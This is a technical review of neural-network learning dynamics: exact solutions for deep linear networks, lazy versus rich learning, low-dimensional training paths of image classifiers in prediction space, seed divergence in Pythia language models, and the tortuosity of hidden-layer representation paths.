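| Time | Strength of the mode with s = 3 | Strength of the mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1T | 0.36 | 0.007 |
| 2T | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| 3T | 3.00 | 0.29 |
| 4T | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| 5T | 3.00 | 0.96 |

The stronger mode reaches half strength at about 1.33T and the weaker one at about 3.45T. The stronger mode takes 0.73T to grow from 10 to 90 percent, and by then the weaker one has reached only 3 percent. The network's path therefore runs first almost entirely along one axis and then along the other, which makes it longer than the straight line between its endpoints.

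If both modes start at a millionth instead of a thousandth, they reach half strength at 2.49T and 6.91T, but the climbs take as long as before. As the starting weights shrink, the fraction of the run taken up by the climbs approaches zero.

A network without the hidden layer follows T du/dt = s − u. Both modes then reach half strength at about 0.69T, and neither shows a plateau. The 2013 paper also covers deeper networks. With L weight matrices of equal starting strength,

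$$T\frac{du}{dt} = L\,u^{\,2-2/L}\,(s-u),$$

which reduces to the shallow equation for L = 1 and the mode equation for L = 2. With more matrices, a weak mode gets going even more slowly and then rises more abruptly.

Random starting weights aren't exactly aligned or balanced, but small ones are close enough for the solution to be a good approximation. The difference a² − b² stays constant during training. If a starts at 0.05 and b at 0.02, the difference is 0.0021, so by the time their product reaches 3, both are about 1.73 and differ by less than a thousandth. The couplings between modes fade during training. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed the predicted curves closely. The solution doesn't apply to a network that has already learned a lot when training begins.

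### Broad categories before narrow ones

The same solution describes the hidden layer. Item i sits at $\sqrt{u_k}\,q_k(i)$ along the direction for mode k, and the layer's Gram matrix is

$$G(t) = \sum_k u_k(t)\, q_k q_k^\top .$$

Nothing in this formula has to be estimated from the trained network. For the four items, again starting every mode at 0.001, it gives these distances in the hidden layer:

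| Time | Canary to salmon | Canary to oak |
|---|---|---|
| 1T | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 2T | 0.32 | 0.83 |
| 3T | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| 5T | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| End of training | 1.41 | 1.65 |

At 2T, the canary is 2.6 times as far from the oak as from the salmon. The animals have separated from the plants but are still close to each other. By the end, the ratio has fallen to about 1.2. Psychologists call this pattern progressive differentiation.

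To show that the result doesn't depend on a hand-made table, Saxe and colleagues analysed data from a model of evolution. The items are the tips of a family tree. Each property starts at the root with the value +1 or −1 and has a small chance of flipping along every branch. They proved that the modes of such data follow the splits in the tree, and that splits nearer the root have larger singular values. A deep linear network must therefore learn the splits from the root outwards.

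The order depends on the strength of the modes, though, and breadth matters only insofar as it affects strength. The paper constructs hierarchies in which a middle or lower level has the larger singular values, because groups at that level have opposite properties. The network would then learn these narrower distinctions first.

Between jumps, the network makes systematic mistakes. The modes that all living things share and that all animals share both raise the predicted value for "salmon flies", and only the later canary–salmon mode cancels this. In the example, this value rises to about 0.38 at 2.6T before falling back to 0, although the total error over the table never increases. Saxe and colleagues compare this to children's belief that worms have bones, which nobody could have taught them. A shallow network starting from the same state never shows such a rise and fall. Someone who examined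 only the checkpoint at 2.6T might conclude that the network has learned something false about salmon, when it has not yet learned what distinguishes salmon from canaries.

### Where the names of the stages come from

In this network, we can say what a turn in the path means. At about 2.15T, the second mode passes half strength, and the network is learning to distinguish animals from plants. We know this because we can find the modes by decomposing the data before training starts, then use the theory to match each jump to a mode.

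The name "animal" is still shorthand for a mode that combines moving, lacking roots, and some tendency to fly or swim. These properties occur together in this data set, so nothing in the data requires the network to represent them separately, and we cannot tell from the path whether one matters more than another. The canary–salmon and oak–rose modes have equal singular values, so any rotation of the two within their shared plane is an equally valid pair of modes. People choose these two because they are easier to describe.

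If the items lie on a ring and neighbours share more properties than distant items do, the modes are waves around the ring, ordered from low to high frequency, rather than categories. A property that cuts across the whole hierarchy, such as being male or female, can form its own mode.

Noise can also hide a real category from the network. Suppose a category of $K_o$ items and $K_f$ properties lies among $N_o$ items and $N_f$ properties. Its properties occur with probability p within the category, and every other pairing has probability q. Saxe and colleagues define its coherence as

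$$C = \frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\cdot\frac{K_o K_f}{\sqrt{N_o N_f}}$$

and show that the network doesn't learn the category at all if C is 1 or less. Among 1,000 items and 1,600 properties, with the first factor equal to 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26 and is learnable. One with 30 of each has 0.71 and is not.

The names also apply to directions in the hidden layer rather than to individual units, because the solution determines the hidden layer only up to a rotation. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from different small random weights, the Gram matrices were nearly identical, but the individual units responded differently, each to a mixture of distinctions.

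### Lazy and rich learning

With large starting weights, a network can learn the same task while its hidden layer barely changes. Researchers call this lazy learning, and they call it rich learning when the representation changes to fit the task. The equation for u before we set a = b explains the difference. Write λ for the constant b² − a². Since (a² + b²)² = λ² + 4u²,

$$T\frac{du}{dt} = \sqrt{\lambda^2 + 4u^2}\;(s-u).$$

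For λ = 0 this is the mode equation. If |λ| is large, the root stays close to |λ|, so every mode approaches its final strength at the same exponential rate, as in a shallow network.

*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the network exactly over this whole range, including for starting weights that aren't aligned with the modes. The solution still assumes whitened inputs and requires the same λ for every hidden direction. The next table applies these results to the modes with s = 3 and s = 1. The product ab starts at 0.001 in each case, so the three networks start with the same output. The squared first-layer weight, a², is the mode's strength in the hidden layer's Gram matrix.

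| Starting weights | a² for s = 3, start to end | a² for s = 1, start to end | Half strength of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (λ = 0) | 0.001 to 3.00 | 0.001 to 1.00 | 1.33T and 3.45T |
| First layer larger (λ = −10) | 10.00 to 10.83 | 10.00 to 10.10 | 0.07T for both |
| Second layer larger (λ = 10) | 0.00 to 0.83 | 0.00 to 0.10 | 0.07T for both |

In the second row, the hidden layer hardly changes. It starts and ends with the two modes at equal strength, so its geometry reflects almost nothing about the task, even though the output is correct.

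Whether the run in the third row looks lazy depends on which quantity one measures. The usual test for lazy learning is whether the neural tangent kernel, a table of how much training on one input changes the output for another, stays almost fixed. It does here, because the large second layer dominates the kernel. But the small first layer still takes on the structure of the task. The angle between the starting and final Gram matrices, a distance that ignores overall scale, is even larger than in the balanced network, at 38 degrees compared with 27.

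Dominé and colleagues tested whether this weak structure is useful. They trained networks on a hierarchy of living things, taught them a new property of one item, and checked whether the networks extended it to related items. Balanced networks and those with a larger second layer did, but networks with a larger first layer did not.

Dominé and colleagues prove that when the layers are exactly balanced, the final representation matches the task however large the initial weights are. But large random weights are generally not balanced. When Saxe and colleagues trained two networks from large random weights, both learned the same function but ended with different Gram matrices, because much of the structure in such a matrix comes from the random start. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows why the matrices can differ: the same linear network has many solutions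 to a task, and only those with small weights must have a similarity structure set by the task.

A network can also switch from lazy to rich learning during training. If its input and output layers differ in size, one of the two lopsided starts produces this switch, because the network cannot fit the task without eventually turning its hidden directions. A representation that stays still early in training may therefore move later.

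### What carries over to nonlinear networks

The proofs cover only linear networks. In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues compared their predicted curves with a simulated network whose hidden units apply tanh, an S-shaped function, and which was trained on 32 inputs with 1,000 properties drawn from a five-level family tree. The modes they tracked followed sigmoid curves close to the predicted ones, with some delay. They caution that the agreement probably depends on the task. Since tanh is almost linear near zero, the theory should be accurate at first for a network that starts with small weights, and become less accurate as the activations grow.

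The evidence for progressive differentiation in nonlinear networks also comes from simulation. Rogers and McClelland trained a nonlinear network on plants and animals, and its hidden layer separated the two groups first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers. The 2018 paper shows that path beside the calculated path of a linear network, and the two look much alike. *Neural networks* (2023), an overview of the field, describes the match to this kind of development as qualitative, which seems fair. The comparison does not extend to networks that need their nonlinearity to solve the task, because a linear network could not learn such a task.

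Some results change in nonlinear networks. Dominé and colleagues cite work by Kunin and colleagues in which a larger second layer leads to fast, rich learning in a nonlinear network but lazy learning in the linear one. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) studies networks whose units replace negative sums with zero by calculating the training of modules built from linear networks.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, report that linear classifiers and deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 move through similar regions of prediction space, although the linear classifiers fit the data less well. They explain this with the mathematics of a single layer of weights, so the explanation doesn't involve the mode equation.

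Their analysis also shows why the whitening assumption matters so much. Pixels in real photographs are strongly correlated, so the data vary far more along some directions than others. In a single-layer linear model, the error along a direction with variance κ shrinks by the factor 1 − ακ at each step, where α is the learning rate. With α = 0.5, halving the error takes one step along a direction of variance 1 and about 138 steps along a direction of variance 0.01. So a network with no hidden layer can also learn some things long before others, in an order that depends on the inputs' variance along each direction. When a real network learns broad distinctions before narrow ones, we can't tell from the order alone which of the two mechanisms produced it.

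## Training paths of 150,000 image classifiers in prediction space

Researchers can calculate the path of a linear network from its data, but most networks have no such solution. To find out whether those networks learn along similar paths, researchers have to train many of them and compare. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues did this for six types of image classifier in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (2023). They saved 151,407 checkpoints from 2,296 training runs and found that most of the checkpoints lie near one thin surface, or manifold, in prediction space.

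Much of the agreement between the paths seems to come from the photographs and the common starting point, and the networks' designs may have little to do with it. Prediction space leaves out the hidden layers, so two networks can follow the same path through it with different features.

### Ignorance, truth and the distance between them

With N training images and C classes, prediction space has N(C − 1) dimensions, because the probabilities for each image add up to 1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so its prediction space has 450,000 dimensions.

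Two landmarks in this space are "ignorance", where each of the C classes has probability 1/C on every image, and "truth", where the correct class always has probability 1. A network with the usual random starting weights begins near ignorance, and one that fits its training data ends near truth.

To compare two networks on one image, multiply their probabilities class by class, take the square roots and add them up. This overlap is 1 if the networks agree exactly and 0 if they put all their probability on different classes. The Bhattacharyya distance is the negative logarithm of the overlap, averaged over the images:

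$$d_B(P, Q) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sqrt{p_n(c)\, q_n(c)} .$$

A network classifies one photograph of a cat as either "cat" or "dog". If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.8, its overlap with ignorance, which gives each class a probability of 0.5, is √(0.8 × 0.5) + √(0.2 × 0.5) = 0.949, and −ln 0.949 = 0.053.

| Output | Cat | Dog | Distance from ignorance | Distance from truth | Progress |
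|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.347 | 0 |
| Partly trained | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.053 | 0.112 | 0.41 |
| Nearly trained | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.166 | 0.026 | 0.71 |
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0.347 | 0 | 1 |

(The next part explains the last column.) The distance from truth is half the cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training minimises.

Without the logarithm, the overlaps would multiply across images. Two networks with an overlap of 0.95 on every image would have a joint overlap of about $10^{-1114}$ over 50,000 images, and almost any two networks would look equally far apart.

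The Bhattacharyya distance violates the triangle inequality, so it is unsuitable for measuring the length of a path. In the table, the distances from ignorance to the partly trained network and from there to truth add up to 0.165, less than half the direct distance of 0.347. Mao and colleagues use the Bhattacharyya distance to compare pairs of points, and a different distance to define the geodesic.

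### Progress instead of clock time

Suppose a large network needs 5 passes through the data to reach a point that a small one reaches after 20. Comparing them pass by pass would show a large difference even if they followed the same route. Mao and colleagues therefore replace training time with progress, which locates a checkpoint relative to the geodesic from ignorance to truth.

The square roots of an image's class probabilities form a point on a sphere, because their squares add up to 1. Along the geodesic, every image's point moves from ignorance to truth on an arc, and all the images complete the same fraction of their arcs at the same time. With two classes, the arc is 45 degrees long. The partly trained network is 26.6 degrees from truth, so its progress is (45 − 26.6)/45 = 0.41. With many images, a checkpoint generally lies off the geodesic, and its progress is the fraction α at which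 the geodesic comes closest to it:

$$s = \arg\min_{\alpha \in [0,1]} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n} \arccos \sum_{c} \sqrt{p_n(c)\, g_n^{\alpha}(c)} ,$$

where $g^\alpha$ is the point a fraction α of the way along. By interpolating between checkpoints, the group obtained a point for every run at every level of progress. The distance between two runs is then the Bhattacharyya distance between their points at equal progress, averaged over all levels from 0 to 1.

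Networks with the same progress can differ in accuracy. A network that is completely certain about every image has a progress of 1 whenever its error rate is below 1 − 1/√C, which is 68 percent for ten classes. In the actual runs, though, progress accounted for 95 percent of the variation in training error and 88 percent of the variation in test error.

No ordinary training run could follow the geodesic. One percent of the way along it, the classifier gives the correct class of every CIFAR-10 image a probability of 10.8 percent and each other class 9.9 percent, so it already classifies every image correctly. A network would need all the answers at the start, as it would to follow the direct route for layers. Real runs moved away from the geodesic and came back towards it near truth. Mao and colleagues suggest that this is because networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late, whereas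 predictions for all images improve at the same rate along the geodesic.

### Axes that count negatively

To plot the checkpoints, the group used a variant of principal component analysis (PCA) called intensive PCA, or InPCA, which starts from a table D of the distances between all pairs of checkpoints. It computes

$$W = -\tfrac{1}{2}\, H D H ,$$

where H subtracts the averages as it does in Angular CKA, though here over checkpoints instead of inputs. The eigenvectors of W supply the axes, and each eigenvalue measures how much its axis contributes to the distances.

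Eigenvalues can be negative because the Bhattacharyya distances in D, unlike squared straight-line distances, do not fit into ordinary space. In the cat photograph example, if ignorance is at 0 on a line and truth is at √0.347 = 0.589, the partly trained network must be 0.244 along the line to be at the right distance from both. The square of its height above the line must then be −0.007, which is impossible for a real height. We can instead give the network a height of 0.084 and subtract the square rather than add it: 0.244² − 0.084² = 0.053.

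Mao and colleagues call these axes "time-like" because special relativity treats time in the same way. InPCA reproduces every distance exactly when all the axes are included, but plots of the first few can mislead because viewers naturally add the separation along a time-like axis instead of subtracting it. For example, the second CIFAR-10 axis is time-like, and well-trained networks appear more than 4 units from truth on the plots, although their Bhattacharyya distance from truth is below 0.2.

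To measure how much of the structure d axes preserve, the group uses "explained stress":

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{k>d} \Lambda_k^2}{\sum_k \Lambda_k^2}} ,$$

where $\Lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues in order of size. Squaring them gives the largest differences between checkpoints the most weight. A few axes can therefore score well and still miss small differences between networks.

### The runs and their dimensions

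The CIFAR-10 networks had between 0.3 million and 43.9 million weights. The architectures were a fully connected network, a plain convolutional network (AllCNN), a small and a large ResNet, a ConvMixer and a vision transformer (ViT). The researchers varied the optimizer (gradient descent with and without momentum, and Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight), the batch size, the weight decay and whether training used altered copies of the images. They trained from ten random seeds and saved the network about 70 times during each run.

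For ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained two ResNets from five seeds each and a ViT from three, and obtained 792 checkpoints.

| Images | Explained stress, 3 dimensions | Explained stress, 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training | 84% | 96% |

These figures are informative because thousands of runs share the same few directions, whereas a single smooth path often looks simple in such an analysis. The group found nothing similar in weight space, where the share of variation that the top few components explained fell in proportion to the number of random starts.

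The paths were also low-dimensional under ordinary PCA of the probabilities, with three axes explaining 91 percent of the variance on the training images. But PCA placed the architectures much further apart, and the geodesic no longer looked far from all the runs. So the finer layout of the paths depends on using the Bhattacharyya distance, but their low dimension does not.

Mao and colleagues also built a new set of axes from just four points: ignorance, truth, an average of checkpoints from early in training and an average of those from late in training. When they excluded the checkpoints far from the surface, the new axes preserved the distances about as well as the original three. The surface is therefore roughly what one would expect if all the networks leave ignorance in one common direction and approach truth in another. They connect this with earlier work by Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall,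 who found that networks tend to learn the same images in the same order.

The sample somewhat favours agreement, because the group started 3,120 configurations and dropped about a quarter that failed to train. About 1,500 checkpoints from 370 of the remaining runs lay well away from the surface and had an error rate of 90 percent, no better than guessing. More than half of these networks later reached zero training error.

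The start of a path can also be misleading. On ImageNet, a standard software setting in the ResNets' normalisation layers put some untrained networks almost as far from ignorance as truth is. The effect disappears within 5 to 10 updates. The group left the first checkpoint out of its plots, which would otherwise have shown the paths beginning with a large movement unrelated to learning.

### What moves a path and what does not

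When the group clustered the CIFAR-10 runs by the distances between their paths, the clusters mostly matched the architectures. The convolutional networks formed one large cluster, and the fully connected networks and ViTs formed another. Within each cluster, paths were about 0.1 apart on average, compared with a distance of 1.15 between ignorance (equal probability for every class) and truth (the correct labels). Runs that differed only in their random seed typically stayed within 0.05 of their average.

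The optimizer and batch size had the next largest effect on the paths, though it was far smaller than that of architecture. Adam produced a recognisable group of paths only among the convolutional networks. Weight decay, learning rate and data augmentation made little difference on the training images, but augmentation split the paths of the fully connected networks and ViTs into two groups on the test images.

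The large ResNet followed nearly the same path as the small one but made more progress in the same number of updates. The larger of the two ImageNet ResNets also progressed faster. Mao and colleagues conclude that larger networks make the same kinds of predictions and simply learn faster. If so, a small network might match a large one with better training, but they did not test this.

In the most surprising experiment, the group started networks far from ignorance. They trained AllCNN networks to fit CIFAR-10 images with random labels, assigned in three different ways, and then switched to the correct labels. A geodesic from such a starting point to truth stays at least 0.83 away from ignorance, but the networks came back to within 0.1 to 0.5 of ignorance and joined the usual route. By a progress of about 0.27, which they typically reached within three passes through the data, most were less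 than 0.15 from networks that had started normally.

This is strong evidence that networks starting elsewhere move toward the usual path, at least in the one configuration the group tried. The early training still had a lasting effect. On the test images, the retrained networks came close to the normal ones midway, then diverged again and ended with more errors.

### Why so few dimensions

The runs that fitted random labels also had a low dimension, so patterns in the labels are not necessary for one. To look for other causes, Mao and colleagues created artificial inputs with 200 entries each, labelled them with a randomly weighted network and trained other networks to reproduce the labels. They used one data set that varied far more in some directions than in others, as photographs do, and one that varied equally in all directions. Ten dimensions captured at least 87 percent of the structure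 in both cases, so uneven data are not necessary either, provided all the runs start with nearly equal probabilities for every class.

When the runs started from ten widely separated points, their paths merged quickly on uneven data but stayed more clearly apart on even data. Ten dimensions still captured most of the structure in the even case.

In a follow-up, *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (2025), Mao and colleagues explain this mathematically. Physicists call a model "sloppy" if a few combinations of its parameters largely determine its behaviour and each of the rest matters less than the one before, by a roughly constant factor. The possible predictions of such a model form a "hyper-ribbon", which is long in one direction, narrower in the next, and so on. This usually happens because the model cannot produce many different outputs. That cannot be the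 reason for deep networks, which can fit even random labels.

The analysis uses linear regression with a single layer of weights. Let r be the list of errors on the n training examples, y the list of correct answers, and $K = XX^\top/n$ the Gram matrix of the raw inputs divided by n. With learning rate α, the single-layer rule from the previous section becomes

$$r_{t+1} = (I - \alpha K)\, r_t .$$

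If the starting weights are random with variance $\sigma_w^2$, every run begins with the error −y plus some scatter. Taking all the points on all the paths over T updates, their covariance is

$$P(T) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (I - \alpha K)^t \left( y y^\top + \sigma_w^2 K \right) (I - \alpha K)^t - \bar r\, \bar r^\top ,$$

where $\bar r$ is the average error. The term $yy^\top$ describes the path that all the runs share, and $\sigma_w^2 K$ describes their scatter around it. Three factors control the number of dimensions:

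- **The input spectrum.** The analysis assumes that the eigenvalues of K fall as $e^{-(i-1)c}$, where a larger c means more uneven data. The eigenvalues for photographs, text and sound recordings all drop steeply.
- **The size of the starting weights.** What matters is their size relative to the weights that solve the task. Smaller starting weights mean less scatter.
- **The number of updates.** Longer training lets the scatter spread into more directions.

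The shared path is low-dimensional no matter how long training lasts. Even if the largest eigenvalue of K is a million times the smallest, the paper's bound implies that the 21st eigenvalue of the shared part is less than 1 percent of the first.

The scatter is more sensitive to the data. After T updates, it extends over roughly ln(2αT)/c directions before it falls off. With α = 0.5 and c = 0.5, this is 14 directions after 1,000 updates and 18 after 10,000. With a much flatter spectrum, c = 0.05, it is 138 and 184. Small starting weights can make even this much scatter unimportant. Once the weights that solve the task are about nine times as large as the starting weights, fewer than three dimensions hold 95 percent of the variance across a continuous range of conditions.

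The three factors also interact, so more updates do not always increase the dimension. If the starting weights are small and the data fairly even, all the runs fit well after long training and the dimension falls again.

The formula does not depend on having a hidden layer, so the similarity between linear classifiers and deep networks on CIFAR-10 is somewhat informative. Axes computed from the linear classifiers alone represent the combined set of networks well, though they fit the deep networks on their own less closely. A linear classifier that works directly on pixels has no hidden features, so if it moves through much the same region as a ResNet, a low-dimensional path is not evidence that the ResNet has learned particular features.

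The proofs don't cover deep networks. They extend to kernel machines, but these fit a linear model to a fixed nonlinear transformation of the inputs, so they don't learn a representation either. The proofs also assume squared errors and straight-line distances instead of cross-entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance. So the theory shows that data and starting weights can produce such a surface without feature learning, but not that they account for all of the surface found in real networks. Most obviously, it doesn't explain the differences between architectures.

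### Language models separate before they reconverge

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can compare its outputs in much the same way. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) studied already trained models from Pythia, a public family with saved checkpoints. They took five training runs with different random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. They measured how much the runs' predictions differed at 4,662 positions in a text, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard but asymmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

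| Training steps | Difference between seeds | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Nearly constant | All tokens about equally likely |
| 16 to 256 | Falls sharply | Match overall token frequencies |
| 256 to 2,000 | Rises sharply | Begin to depend on context |
| After 2,000 | Falls slowly in the larger models | Become more stable |

The models improved throughout, even while they were becoming more different from each other. The smallest models ended about as different from each other as they had begun. Models trained from different seeds differed least on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the". On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start.

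By contrast, the image classifiers' seeds stayed close together throughout. Part of the difference may come from the task, since nearly all the classifiers end at truth, a single known point, whereas a text can often continue in several ways. Fehlauer and colleagues also compare seeds at equal numbers of steps, so a difference in learning speed would count as a difference in predictions. They warn that the gradual increase of the learning rate early in training may have affected the phases.

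The outputs of larger Pythia models settle well before their weights stop moving. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) describes each checkpoint by the log-probabilities it gives to 10,000 texts. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared distance travelled by the weights grew roughly in proportion to time, while the squared distance travelled by the outputs grew only as about the fifth root of time. At these rates, over a period ten times as long, the squared distance is about ten times as large in weight space but only about 1.6 times as large in output space.

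At the end of training, seeds of the 410-million-weight model differed by about 0.1 bits per byte of text, and models of different sizes differed by 0.15 to 1.7. The group left out two seeds with sudden jumps in their loss, one of which is in Fehlauer's sample. We can't tell from these final differences whether larger language models go further along a shared route, as the ResNets do, or take a different one. That would require comparing the models at equal progress.

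### The same predictions with different features

Networks that are close together in the prediction space of the training images can still behave differently on other images. The fully connected networks had a median training error of 1.5 percent and the large ResNets 0 percent, and both were near the same point in that space. Their test errors were 39.7 and 9.6 percent, so they had clearly learned different things.

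Two networks that make identical predictions on every possible image can still have hidden layers that differ by an invertible linear map. If their predictions are only similar, their representations can differ by more than that. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small loss on the data while their representations are far from being linear transformations of each other. The same paper finds dissimilar representations in classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that give high probability to the same labels, as most networks near truth do.

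Language models are also more alike in their outputs than in their hidden layers. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares ten models of different designs. For each model, it measures the distances between predictions on a fixed set of texts and the distances between activations on the same texts. The rank correlation between models averaged 0.88 for the prediction distances and 0.62 for the activation distances in a middle layer. Some of this gap may come from arbitrary stretching of the activation axes, which Picozzi shows can lower the correlation without changing any output.

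A path in prediction space can therefore show which images a network learns early and which late, but not what it uses to recognise them. Two networks may both learn to classify ships early in training, one from the shape of the hull and the other from the water around it. If both cues lead to the same predictions on the same photographs, the two networks are at the same point in prediction space.

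## How direct the route of learning is

To tell apart two networks that make the same predictions, one has to look at their hidden layers. Krishnagopal tracks one hidden layer across checkpoints and measures how direct its path is using tortuosity, the ratio of path length to displacement. The preprint reports that paths are less direct for tasks that combine more factors, and that among networks trained on the same task, those with less direct paths are less stable afterwards. It also describes an optimizer that makes the paths more direct.

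The networks are small, mostly with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The appendices list the path lengths and displacements used to compute the ratios, and these values change the interpretation of several results.

### Shares of variation and the Bures distance

At each checkpoint, Krishnagopal records the layer's activations on the same held-out inputs and subtracts each unit's average, which gives a centred activation matrix $H_c$. The state of the layer is then

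$$\rho = \frac{H_c^\top H_c}{\operatorname{tr}(H_c^\top H_c)} .$$

Each diagonal entry of this normalised covariance, ρ, is one unit's share of the total variation, so the diagonal entries add up to 1. The off-diagonal entries show which units vary together. Doubling every activation leaves ρ unchanged.

The Bures distance between two states is

$$d_B(\rho, \sigma) = \sqrt{2 - 2\operatorname{tr}\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma\sqrt{\rho}\right)^{1/2}} ,$$

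where $\sqrt{\rho}$ is the matrix that gives ρ when multiplied by itself. The formula comes from quantum physics, but nothing in its use here depends on physics. It becomes much simpler if the same directions vary independently at both checkpoints. In that case, as Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, point out, it is the ordinary distance between the square roots of the shares:

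$$d_B^2 = \sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{q_i}\right)^2 .$$

The distance cannot exceed √2, or about 1.41, which it reaches when the two states have no direction of variation in common.

The square roots make the length very sensitive to changes in small shares. A change from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.01) has length 0.10, but a change from (0.50, 0.50) to (0.51, 0.49) has length 0.01. CKA has the opposite weakness, since it mostly ignores directions with little variation.

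The same formula can also compare Gram matrices. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) prove in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that it then equals the Procrustes distance, which is measured after rotating one point cloud to fit the other. Krishnagopal applies the formula to the units instead, so a rotation between two checkpoints counts as movement.

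### A tortuosity of 4.3 with nothing rebuilt

The exactly solvable linear network shows what high tortuosity can mean. Consider the case with two modes that start at a strength of 0.001 and grow to 3 and 1. If the inputs are whitened and have zero mean, the hidden layer's variation along each mode's direction equals that mode's strength.

| Time | Strengths | Shares of variation | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
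| Start | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 45.0° |
| 1.45T | 2.00 and 0.018 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 5.4° |
| End | 3.00 and 1.00 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 30.0° |

The angles come from plotting the square roots of the two shares as coordinates. The shares add up to 1, so every state lies on a quarter of a circle with radius 1, and the Bures distance between two states is the length of the straight line between their points. The strong mode grows first and moves the state from 45 degrees to 5.4. Then the weak mode grows and moves it back to 30.

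With frequent checkpoints, the path follows the circle for 39.6 degrees one way and 24.6 degrees back, a total of 1.12 radians. Its ends are only 15 degrees apart, a distance of 0.26, so the tortuosity is 1.12/0.26, or about 4.3.

Yet both modes grow throughout, and the network never discards or rebuilds anything. The path doubles back because the state consists of each mode's share of the total strength, so the second mode's share can grow only if the first's shrinks. The path of the two undivided strengths has a tortuosity of about 1.2.

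Tortuosity also depends on where training starts, even when the network learns the same thing. For the same two modes, it is 2.2 from an initial strength of 0.1 and 4.9 from an initial strength of one millionth.

A small displacement can raise the tortuosity even more. If the modes have strengths 3 and 2, the path shortens from 1.12 to 0.80. But the final shares of 0.60 and 0.40 are close to the initial ones, so the displacement is only 0.10 and the tortuosity rises to 7.9. If the two modes had equal strength, their shares would end where they began and the tortuosity would be undefined.

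Krishnagopal allows that extra length may come from intermediate features that the computation needs, and does not claim that direct paths are better. Some evidence fits this view. In *Representations Have Trajectories*, Gowda and Mittal (2026) trained 4,084 small networks to reproduce the outputs of a random linear map. They tracked the stable rank, which is the total variation divided by the variation along the strongest direction. In 187 runs (4.6 percent), the stable rank fell to 1.5 or less in some layer and later recovered. Of these runs, 83 percent reached a training loss below 0.001, compared with 35 percent of the runs whose stable rank stayed high.

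The difference remained after the group adjusted for architecture, optimizer, activation function, depth and the rank of the target. They warn against interpreting it as causal, because the classification uses the last epoch as well as the earlier ones. By their criterion, the linear network with strengths 3 and 2 would count as a "collapse and recovery", because its stable rank falls from 2 to 1.12 and then rises to 1.67.

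### Tasks that combine more factors

Krishnagopal's main experiment uses inputs of ten independent random numbers. In one version, the network classifies each input by the signs of its first k numbers, with one class for each of the $2^k$ combinations. After 180 passes through the data, the average tortuosity over ten seeds was 1.26, 1.61, 1.84 and 2.05 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

A linear classifier can solve this version of the task without any interaction between factors, although the preprint describes k as the interaction order, the number of factors that the network must combine. The classifier can score each class by summing the first k inputs, each multiplied by the sign that the class assigns to it. The class whose signs all match those of the inputs always gets the highest score. As k grows, the layer has to represent more factors, but they need not interact, so the increase in tortuosity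 can't be a sign of interaction alone.

The other version does require interaction from k = 2 upwards. The label is the parity of the first k signs (whether an odd or even number are positive), so there are two classes at every order. Krishnagopal first stopped each run at 75 percent validation accuracy, then trained other runs for fixed numbers of updates.

| Parity order | Updates to 75% accuracy | Path length | Displacement | Tortuosity | After 20 updates | After 60 | After 300 |
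|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 1.72 | 1.71 | 2.29 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 31.9 | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.87 | 1.80 | 2.28 | 3.15 |
| 4 | 175.3 | 3.69 | 0.89 | 4.18 | 1.97 | 2.60 | 5.14 |

(The last three columns give the tortuosity of the runs with a fixed number of updates.)

The rise in tortuosity from 1.01 in order-1 runs to 4.18 in order-4 runs partly reflects how long the runs lasted. Order-1 runs stopped after 1.9 updates on average, and a path with a single step always has a tortuosity of 1. Order-4 runs had about 175 updates, so their paths had more chances to bend.

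The trend remains in the runs of equal length, which don't have this problem. Within each seed, Krishnagopal fitted a line through the four tortuosities, and the ten slopes were reliably positive at every budget from 20 to 300 updates. Orders 2 and 3 are hard to tell apart, though, and after 60 updates their ranking is reversed. Most of the evidence comes from how order 1 and order 4 each differ from the rest.

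Displacement also shrinks as the order rises, from 1.26 for order 1 to 0.89 for order 4 after 300 updates, while path length grows from 1.60 to 4.59. The longer path alone would multiply tortuosity by 2.9, and the shorter displacement raises that factor to 4.0.

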